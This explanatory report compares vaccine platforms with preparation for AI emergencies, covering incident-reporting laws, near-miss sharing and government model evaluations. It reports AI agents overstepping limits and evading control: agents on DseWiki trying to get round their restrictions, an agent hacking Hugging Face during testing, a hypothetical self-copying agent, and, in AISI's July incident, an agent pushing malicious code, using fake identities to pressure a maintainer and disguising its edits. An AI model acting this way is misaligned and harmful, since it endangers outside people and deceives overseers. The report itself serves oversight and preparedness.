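# General-purpose preparation for AI emergencies, on the model of vaccine platforms

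## How vaccine platforms work and what an AI equivalent would need

General-purpose preparation for AI emergencies is capacity that governments and AI companies build before an emergency and could use against many different threats, including ones nobody foresaw. One model for it is the vaccine platform, a tested method of making vaccines in which most parts stay fixed and the manufacturer changes one part for each new disease. In January 2020 the US company Moderna used such a platform to design a COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of that year.

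General readiness of this kind differs from threat-specific preparation, which is designed for one named danger. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for the genes of dangerous pathogens, which may help against an engineered virus but not against a cyberattack. It is an open question whether AI has any general method that deserves to be called a platform. The answer depends partly on how much of the vaccine makers' success in 2020 came from their platform and how much came from other factors.

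### How an mRNA vaccine is made

To make a conventional vaccine, manufacturers typically grow a weakened virus in large vats of cells, then extract and filter it. The equipment and know-how are specific to each product. Daniel Gastfriend, a former visiting scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, estimated in a talk before the pandemic that switching a factory from one vaccine to another takes six to twelve months, and that building a new factory takes three to five years.

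Vaccines made with messenger RNA (mRNA) avoid this problem. mRNA is a cell's working copy of a gene, and it carries the gene's instructions out of the nucleus to the machinery that builds proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers manufactured mRNA, which the recipient's own cells use to build a single protein from the virus. The immune system then learns to attack that protein.

*SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how the government and company scientists who developed Moderna's vaccine made the laboratory version. They started with a DNA template, with standard stretches on either side of the code for the chosen protein. An enzyme copied the template into mRNA, using a modified form of uridine, one of the four chemical letters of RNA. (Unmodified foreign mRNA provokes an immune reaction. Katalin Karikó and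 Drew Weissman published the way round that problem in 2005, according to *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?* by the think tank Institute for Progress.) Other enzymes added a cap to one end of the mRNA. After purifying the mRNA, the scientists mixed it in an acidic solution with four kinds of lipid (fatty molecule), which formed tiny particles around it. They then neutralised, filtered and froze the mixture.

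For a different disease, the designer replaces the protein code in the middle of the template. The lipid particle and most of the production process can stay the same. In *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021), Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, said the particle took years of work because it has to protect the mRNA on its way into the cell without setting off the body's defences. He said the platform's safety record also carried over, noting that Moderna had produced more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before COVID-19 appeared. Regulators can draw on that safety record when they assess the next product.

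Moderna invested nearly ten years and over $2 billion in the fixed parts, according to its chairman, Noubar Afeyan, in *Protecting Human Health through Biotechnology Breakthroughs and Platforms* (2021). At the end of that period, in early 2020, no regulator had yet approved an mRNA medicine.

### From sequence to authorisation

The table follows Moderna's vaccine through 2020, counting days from January 11.

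| Date | Step | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna settles the design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| February 24 | Moderna ships the batch | 44 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose (phase 1) | 65 |
| May 29 | The phase 2 trial begins, with 600 participants in all | 139 |
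| July | The phase 3 trial begins, with 30,000 participants in all | about 200 |
| November 30 | Moderna announces 94% efficacy | 324 |
| December 18 | The US Food and Drug Administration authorises emergency use | 342 |

The design and shipping dates come from the fact-checking site Gigafact, and the others come from Hoge's testimony. Corbett and colleagues date the release of the sequence to January 10, which would add a day to each count. Moderna's figures, 25 days to a first batch and 63 days to human testing, fit a count that starts on January 13.

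The platform sped up the steps at the top of the table. Corbett and colleagues estimate that making a conventional protein vaccine to clinical standard typically takes more than a year, and Moderna had its first batch in under four weeks. But getting from the first volunteer to authorisation took another 277 days, about four-fifths of the whole period. Early trial phases test safety, dose and immune response in small groups, and a phase 3 trial tests whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than people who received a placebo. The phase 3 result has to wait until enough participants have caught the disease, however quickly the manufacturer designed the vaccine.

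Money and policy shortened this stretch. According to the Institute for Progress, Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme of about $18 billion, let companies combine trials, run them in parallel, and manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. If the trials had failed, the government would have paid for useless doses.

Supply still lagged, even though the method can produce a design in two days. By the end of 2020 Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses to the US government, enough to give fewer than nine million people two doses. By late February 2021 the total had passed 45 million, and nearly half a million Americans had died. Hoge identified the filling of vials as a recent constraint, and the company was seeking permission to put up to 15 doses in each vial to speed up filling.

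### What earlier research supplied

The platform gave Moderna a way to deliver an instruction to cells. Scientists had largely solved the separate problem of which instruction to send through earlier work on other viruses.

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein on their surface, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike in its shape before fusion. US government scientists and their collaborators had studied MERS, a deadly coronavirus that spreads poorly between people, and had found that two small substitutions in the protein held the spike in that earlier shape. The same change worked on the spikes of related viruses. An mRNA vaccine with the stabilised MERS spike then protected mice against a lethal dose of MERS. So when the new coronavirus's sequence appeared, Corbett and colleagues made the two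 substitutions on a computer within 24 hours, without further experiments to check them. Production for human use began within five days.

If the pandemic virus had come from a family that nobody had studied, Moderna could presumably have made mRNA just as fast, but it would have had much weaker grounds for choosing what the mRNA should encode. Although the company's executives had an obvious interest in crediting the platform, Hoge himself testified that Moderna began working on coronavirus vaccines in 2015, and the paper's title credits preparedness for a "prototype pathogen". Supporters of general readiness and supporters of threat-specific preparation can therefore both cite this case.

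The prototype-pathogen strategy tries to replace this luck with planning. Researchers choose a representative virus from each dangerous family and develop a vaccine against it in advance. Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious-disease institute during the pandemic, outlined the steps in the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*. Researchers would take the seven or eight most likely families and carry a prototype vaccine for each through a phase 1 trial. When a new relative emerged, they would adjust the prototype and go straight into an efficacy trial. Planners would still have to guess the new virus's family, though not the virus itself.

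That guess is manageable in virology because the list is short. *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential* (Adalja and Inglesby, 2025) counts 25 families that can infect humans, and only some of those both spread widely through the air and lack vaccines or treatments for their main members. The smallpox family, for instance, has caused terrible pandemics, but governments already stockpile vaccines and drugs that work against several of its members. No comparable list exists for the ways an AI system might cause harm.

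### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body founded in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, aims in *The 100 Days Mission* to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. (The journalist Ann Danaiya Usher notes that this was Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, so the figure differs from Moderna's 342.) Modellers at Imperial College London, commissioned by CEPI, estimated that vaccines within 100 days could have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

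How close researchers are to being able to make a vaccine in 100 days depends on the virus. *The 100 Days Mission* (Kelland, 2024), an article for CEPI, reported more confidence about a new coronavirus or poxvirus than about a new member of the paramyxoviruses, a large and varied family that includes measles and Nipah. Fauci called the goal "wishful thinking in some respects". He thought researchers could probably have a vaccine in 100 days with evidence from a mid-sized trial, but doubted they could complete a 30,000-person trial, and he saw little prospect of making enough doses for everyone in that time.

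The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's latest *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the 100-day target was not yet achievable in many areas. It found that funding was declining and that clinical-trial networks were short of money between outbreaks. It also judged that the arrangements for coordination and rapid activation had not been tested enough.

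### Where vaccine platforms fall short

CEPI scores platforms on six qualities, including adaptability, regulatory familiarity and readiness of facilities. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reported that, on that assessment, no platform suits every scenario. RNA vaccines don't suit every type of pathogen, and storage, cost or the need for repeat doses can rule out a platform for a particular outbreak. The Secretariat therefore proposes maintaining several platforms.

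HIV shows a harder limit, because the obstacle is finding a target that the virus can't escape by changing, and delivering a target faster doesn't remove that obstacle. In the 1990s several companies built vaccines from the proteins on the outside of the virus, but those proteins change constantly and the results disappointed. Merck then used a different, common virus to carry HIV genes into the body's cells. In 2007 its human trial showed no benefit, and there was some evidence that the vaccine had made matters worse for some recipients. Neither approach used mRNA, so their results don't show that mRNA fails against HIV, and the Institute for Progress notes that developers are now trying it. Karikó and Weissman's mRNA research set out to find an HIV vaccine, but none has been licensed yet.

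Platforms can also lapse for lack of money. In 2025 the US government cancelled mRNA vaccine projects it had been funding. The Secretariat warned that the cuts to RNA programmes put preparedness at risk, since the United States accounted for 72% of the mRNA candidates in clinical development. It also reported the closure of Project NextGen, a US vaccine programme. Five years after its great success, the method was losing support in the country that had done most to build it. An AI equivalent would also face the cost of keeping capacity ready between emergencies.

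### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or enables serious harm faster than ordinary rule-making or product fixes can address it. Much of the harm from AI is too slow to qualify. A discriminatory hiring tool, for example, may do great damage over several years, but courts, regulators and the vendor have time to deal with it.

How much anyone can do in an emergency depends first on who holds the model. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private or shares them only with chosen partners, and customers send their requests to servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore alter, restrict or withdraw the model for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights.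 It can publish a safer version later but cannot recall the copies already made, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some models of each kind are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though the term has no fixed boundary.

What the model can act on also matters. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, whereas an AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system. Agents can work overnight and in large numbers, so an error or an attack may progress far before a person looks at it.

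Three hypothetical cases show how much AI emergencies could differ. The first is misuse. A criminal group uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, and locks their patient records in a single night. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and is hard or impossible to bring back under it. An agent copies itself from its developer's servers to rented machines and keeps working after staff end its task. The third is an unforeseen failure with no attacker and no runaway agent. Thousands of firms use payment agents built on the same model. A routine update makes the agents misread a common form of invoice, and they send money to the wrong accounts for two days before anyone connects the complaints.

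A plan written for the hospitals would help little with the invoices. The developer could end the payment failure by restoring the previous version of the model, but that remedy isn't available for an open-weight model on a criminal's computer. Proponents of general readiness hope that enough of the work is common to all three cases to be worth doing beforehand.

### Five questions and four steps

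The vaccine record suggests what to ask of any candidate for an AI platform.

1. What stays fixed? With mRNA vaccines it is the delivery particle, the production process and the safety record, and most of the ten years' work went into these. If responders have to rebuild most of a system for each emergency, they have no platform, whatever they call it.
2. What must change for a new threat? For Moderna it was one genetic sequence, and other people's research on MERS had already shown what to put in it. An AI candidate may have an equally neat slot for new information and nobody who knows how to fill it.
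3. How long does the change take? Adaptation time runs from recognising a new threat to having a working response. Moderna had a design after two days and an authorised vaccine after 342, and the longer figure is the relevant one.
4. Has anyone tested it under pressure? Moderna had made mRNA for many human trials before 2020. Its work on COVID-19 even began as a planned rehearsal with the National Institutes of Health to find out how fast the two could respond, according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*.
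5. What can it not reach? HIV has an equivalent in any threat for which nobody can find a usable target, and the people who waited for doses in early 2021 have one in any computer that a safeguard never gets to.

An emergency response also follows a sequence. In a pandemic, surveillance picks up an unusual cluster of illness and laboratories identify the virus. Quarantine and distancing then slow its spread until a vaccine is ready. The same steps apply to an AI emergency, in which responders detect, diagnose, contain and then counter the problem. The steps can overlap, and an operator may well shut a system down before knowing what is wrong with it.

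Detection depends on incident reporting, through which people pass on what they have seen. Governments that can evaluate a model at short notice help with both detection and diagnosis, since they can test whether a suspected danger is real and whether other models share it. Interpretability, a set of methods for finding out what a model computes internally, may allow a deeper diagnosis than the model's outputs alone. Diagnosis could prove much harder in AI than it was in January 2020, when vaccine makers could work from a published genetic sequence. When an agent takes a strange series of actions, investigators have no equivalent of that sequence, and they may have to work out whether the cause is an attack, a fault in the model or a badly written instruction.

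To contain the problem, a developer can replace a deployed model with an earlier version, restrict what it may do, or shut it down. These measures work only if the developer controls the model. Controls built into AI chips and data centres might extend containment to models that the developer does not run, if those models run on such hardware. Countering the threat means changing the defences so that the same thing does not succeed again. For example, a developer can retrain a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories, to block a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. Of all these measures, retraining a classifier looks most like changing the sequence in a vaccine.

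## Incident reporting and near-miss data

Nobody can diagnose or contain a problem they haven't heard about. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority, and New York will do so from January 2027. Like a vaccine platform, a reporting channel stays mostly the same between emergencies. The same companies send the same form to the same office, and only the account of what happened is new. How well the channel works for an unforeseen threat depends mostly on which events the law requires companies to report.

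### From event to report

In 2026, OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission after thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to share information. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), the agents stored results on the site between May 11 and July 2 and left links, answers and hints for later agents. Some tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. Four cybersecurity experts investigated and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September the Commission confirmed that it was examining the report but declined to say when the report had arrived.

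The evidence in that case was on a website that OpenAI didn't run. The first person to notice an AI incident may well be a customer, a victim or an outside researcher. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must tell outsiders how to report incidents to them. In California and New York, members of the public can also report directly to the state.

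Someone at the developer then has to decide whether the law covers the event, and the reporting period begins. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains no time by investigating slowly. Under the EU code, it begins the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the code also covers cases where the developer only suspects a link.

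The two states require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A first report under the EU code has seven parts, including the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and then send a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

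Recipients differ in how they can act on the report. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review it and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't let the office make a developer change or withdraw a model. New York's office has much the same powers and limits. The Commission has stronger powers. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the enforcement actions the Commission can take from August 2026.

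Neither state law requires the recipient of a report to warn other developers. If a company reports a fault to California, a competitor whose model shares the fault may hear nothing until the state publishes an anonymised annual summary. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a report may describe an attack that still works. But it means that a report helps other developers much less than the published coronavirus sequence helped laboratories, any of which could use it to start work.

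### The three laws compared

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators rewrote it before it took effect, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word.

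Both state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both rely on the term "catastrophic risk". For a risk to qualify, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control.

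| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same four events | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
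| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay" in the Act. In the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Cal OES; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same rule for imminent risks | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
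| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
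| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

In both states the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but smaller frontier developers must also report. The code is voluntary, but the duty in the Act also applies to companies that haven't signed the code.

These deadlines are slow for an emergency. Only the 24-hour rule fits an event that unfolds over a day or two, and it applies only when people are in imminent physical danger.

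### One incident under each law

In the earlier example, payment agents misread invoices after an update. Such agents could send $300 million to the wrong accounts over two days without hurting anyone, and the firms could recover most of the money.

In California the developer wouldn't have to report the event. The loss is under $1 billion, but even a $2 billion loss wouldn't qualify, because the model made a mistake and didn't help with a weapon, commit an attack or a crime, or evade anyone's control. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, but it doesn't cover the event either.

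In the EU, the developer would probably have to report the failure as serious harm to property, if its model is one of the advanced models the duty covers. A developer that had signed the code would have up to 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. The failure would be over by then, but the Commission could still ask whether other companies' models misread the same invoices.

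The European trigger is more general because it specifies the harm but not the cause. The state laws also specify causes, so they exclude failures whose causes their drafters didn't think of, and even some failures the drafters clearly did think of. If an agent copied its own weights to rented machines and nobody was hurt, California and New York would require the developer to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting the same event.

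Legislators can widen a definition after a surprise, but that is slow. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to three definitions, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident". New York's office can recommend changes in its annual report, first due in 2028, and may add some reporting requirements by regulation. A reporting system therefore adapts in days when its trigger already covers the new threat, but could take years when it doesn't.

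An open definition can make unusual incidents harder to find. Officials at NIST, the US standards agency, have floated a working definition that covers any incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) adds that the harms could be narrowed, for example to national security and public safety. If a hypothetical chatbot had 500 million users and one in a million suffered serious harm in a year, its developer would have 500 incidents to report. Most would be of a familiar kind, and officials would have to search them for any unfamiliar ones. The EU code reduces the load a little by letting companies combine similar incidents in one report.

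Vague wording can also produce too few reports, since the developer is the first to judge what counts. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

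It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking ability. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Legal experts therefore doubted that it applied, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This is a serious gap for early warning, because a developer that tests its models properly should first see many new kinds of failure during testing.

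### What the authorities have received

There is very little public evidence about how the laws work in practice. None of the three authorities appears to have published a count of reports. The web page for California's reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to file a report but gives no figures. The state's first summary is due in 2027, and New York's law isn't yet in force.

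The Commission has confirmed OpenAI's filing on DseWiki, but informal contact may matter more at this stage. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had privately briefed them on hacking incidents before announcing the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission found the companies' accounts insufficient and asked both for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of model use.

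### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Aviation shows why reports of near misses are worth collecting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for sharing the warning with other airlines.

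The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's staff remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

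The scheme avoids much of the difficulty with triggers because the person who saw the event decides whether it is worth reporting, so nobody has to list the hazards in advance. An open definition also causes fewer problems when reports carry no penalty and trained staff sort them. In the invoice example, an engineer who noticed the misreading in a trial run could have reported it before any money moved.

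None of the three AI laws creates anything similar. The EU code mentions near misses only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident to which they seem connected. If no serious incident follows, the developer has no duty to report them. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk, a much higher bar than an odd result in testing.

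Aviation's scheme would be difficult to copy. There are many airlines and pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report described. Some reports would also contain working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, which the scheme's operator couldn't publish. A neutral body could still take reports in confidence, warn every developer with a similar model, and publish only the general lesson. The need extends beyond the United States and Europe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

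Developers can share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting* (NIST, 2026), the Forum's slides for a May 2026 workshop, describes three kinds of shared information. The first is flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model ignore its safeguards). The second is threats to the models themselves, including attempts to gain unauthorised access. The third is newly found capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking or weapons development.

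Companies can use this channel to warn competitors before anyone is hurt, which the reporting laws don't guarantee. If one company finds a new jailbreak, the others can check their own models for it. But the Forum is an industry group with no role in mandatory reporting, so the information companies share there may never reach a government. Its categories also focus more on attackers and dangerous capabilities, and an accidental error about invoices fits none of them well.

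The Forum wants to separate information sharing from mandatory reporting. In its slides, it warns against a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report, presumably because companies would then share less. NASA's scheme rests on similar reasoning, but NASA is a public body and much of what it learns becomes public.

### The British proposals of October 2026

Britain has no equivalent of these reporting laws for AI developers. On October 12, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the amendments would deal with "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and with making sure that investigators can properly review serious AI incidents. If developers had a duty to report near misses, the British scheme would go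 further than the American laws.

That is far from certain. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she pointed out that incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

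Her point about victims matters for diagnosis, because a hospital can report that its records are locked but can't see which model the attackers used or what they asked it to do. Only the developer has logs showing this, and only if the attackers used its servers. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, argued that a reporting duty will achieve little unless companies also monitor their agents as they run. He noted that several agent breaches in 2026 became known only months later.

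### What a report makes possible

The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on preparation for AI emergencies, objects that "reporting is not response". It notes that California, New York and the EU all have reporting laws, but the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. They are right that a report does nothing by itself, since an office with no technical staff, no powers and nobody to call is no better prepared after receiving an alarming one.

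But most of the later steps need information that only a report is likely to supply. Government evaluators who know the exact model version and the inputs that set off a failure can try to reproduce it, then test whether other companies' models fail in the same way. Researchers who want to examine the model's internal workings also need those inputs, and need them soon, because records of them are easily lost or overwritten. A developer deciding how far back to roll a model needs to know when the problem began. Engineers retraining a classifier against a new kind of dangerous request need examples of it.

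For those needs, the EU's reports are much more useful than California's. They at first cover the chain of events and the model involved, and later add the inputs and the safeguards that failed. A developer could meet California's requirements with a short statement that gave an evaluator almost no information.

With open-weight models, there may be no developer or user who will report an incident. The original developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, and a criminal group that has downloaded the weights won't report its own misuse. The authorities would have to learn of the incident from the victims.

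## Government capacity to evaluate models at short notice

When a developer reports that its model has failed in a new way, someone outside the company needs to check the report and find out whether other models share the fault. Britain and the United States both have standing teams that could do this. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US team, part of the standards agency NIST, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in 2026. Both teams test frontier models, often before release.

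AISI's original purpose was close to general readiness. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the institute would study the most advanced AI so that progress didn't surprise Britain and the world. But it isn't a regulator and can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out.

### What an evaluation needs

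To test a closed model, a government needs access to it. AISI and CAISI get access through voluntary agreements with developers, who often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, a model would refuse many test tasks, so the testers wouldn't learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

The testers also need computers on which a dangerous model can run safely. AISI runs its agents in sandboxes, virtual machines that isolate them from the institute's other systems. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models in classified facilities.

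Testing software connects the model to the tasks. AISI wrote a program for this called Inspect, which anyone has been able to use since 2024. Inspect can give a model tools, let it work over many turns, and have a second model grade the result. Testers can change the model or the task without rewriting the rest. AISI has also released tools for building sandboxes and for analysing the long transcripts that agents produce.

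Specialists design the tasks and interpret the results. AISI's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models.

The results then have to reach people who can act on them. AISI shares its findings with developers, who can fix weaknesses before release. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it also works with national security bodies. These include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their systems. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who give it feedback on evaluations.

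Governments can reuse all of these parts for a new threat, but the tasks are much more specific, because each one tests for a danger that somebody had already thought of. AISI spent thousands of hours building tasks that cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society.

An evaluation team is much better at testing for a suspected failure than at anticipating one, as the payment agents that misread invoices show. Their model could score too low on every hacking and biology test to raise concern and still send money to the wrong accounts, because those tests don't involve paying invoices. Once somebody had reported the failure, evaluators could probably write a test for it within days. They would need a few hundred invoices of the right kind and a list of the correct account numbers, and could then use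 Inspect to run the same test on every major model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how fast a government can work when the tests already exist. AISI published its results on April 13, 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The full time from access to publication was probably longer, because AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing, which suggests that it had the model before the announcement. Its published results don't include the date it received access.

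*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's two-part evaluation. The first part used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

Each of those challenges tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. For the second part, AISI therefore used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it try ten times. In each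 attempt, it could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to establish a reliable success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But for a warning, knowing that the model could take over the network at all mattered more than knowing how often it would succeed.

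AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. It could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the range had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

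Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens. In July, AISI warned that lower-budget tests may understate the risk from new models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An evaluator who must answer within days may have to accept an underestimate of the risk.

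AISI had already built both ranges and run other models on them, so it changed only the model it was testing, whereas a vaccine maker changes the vaccine. Reusing tests works well when a new model poses more of a known danger, but a new kind of danger requires new tests.

### The July incident and the pause in testing

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusually frank about what went wrong.

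AISI had tested seven models over 122 runs while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against outsiders on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

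AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from their sandbox. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI said it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

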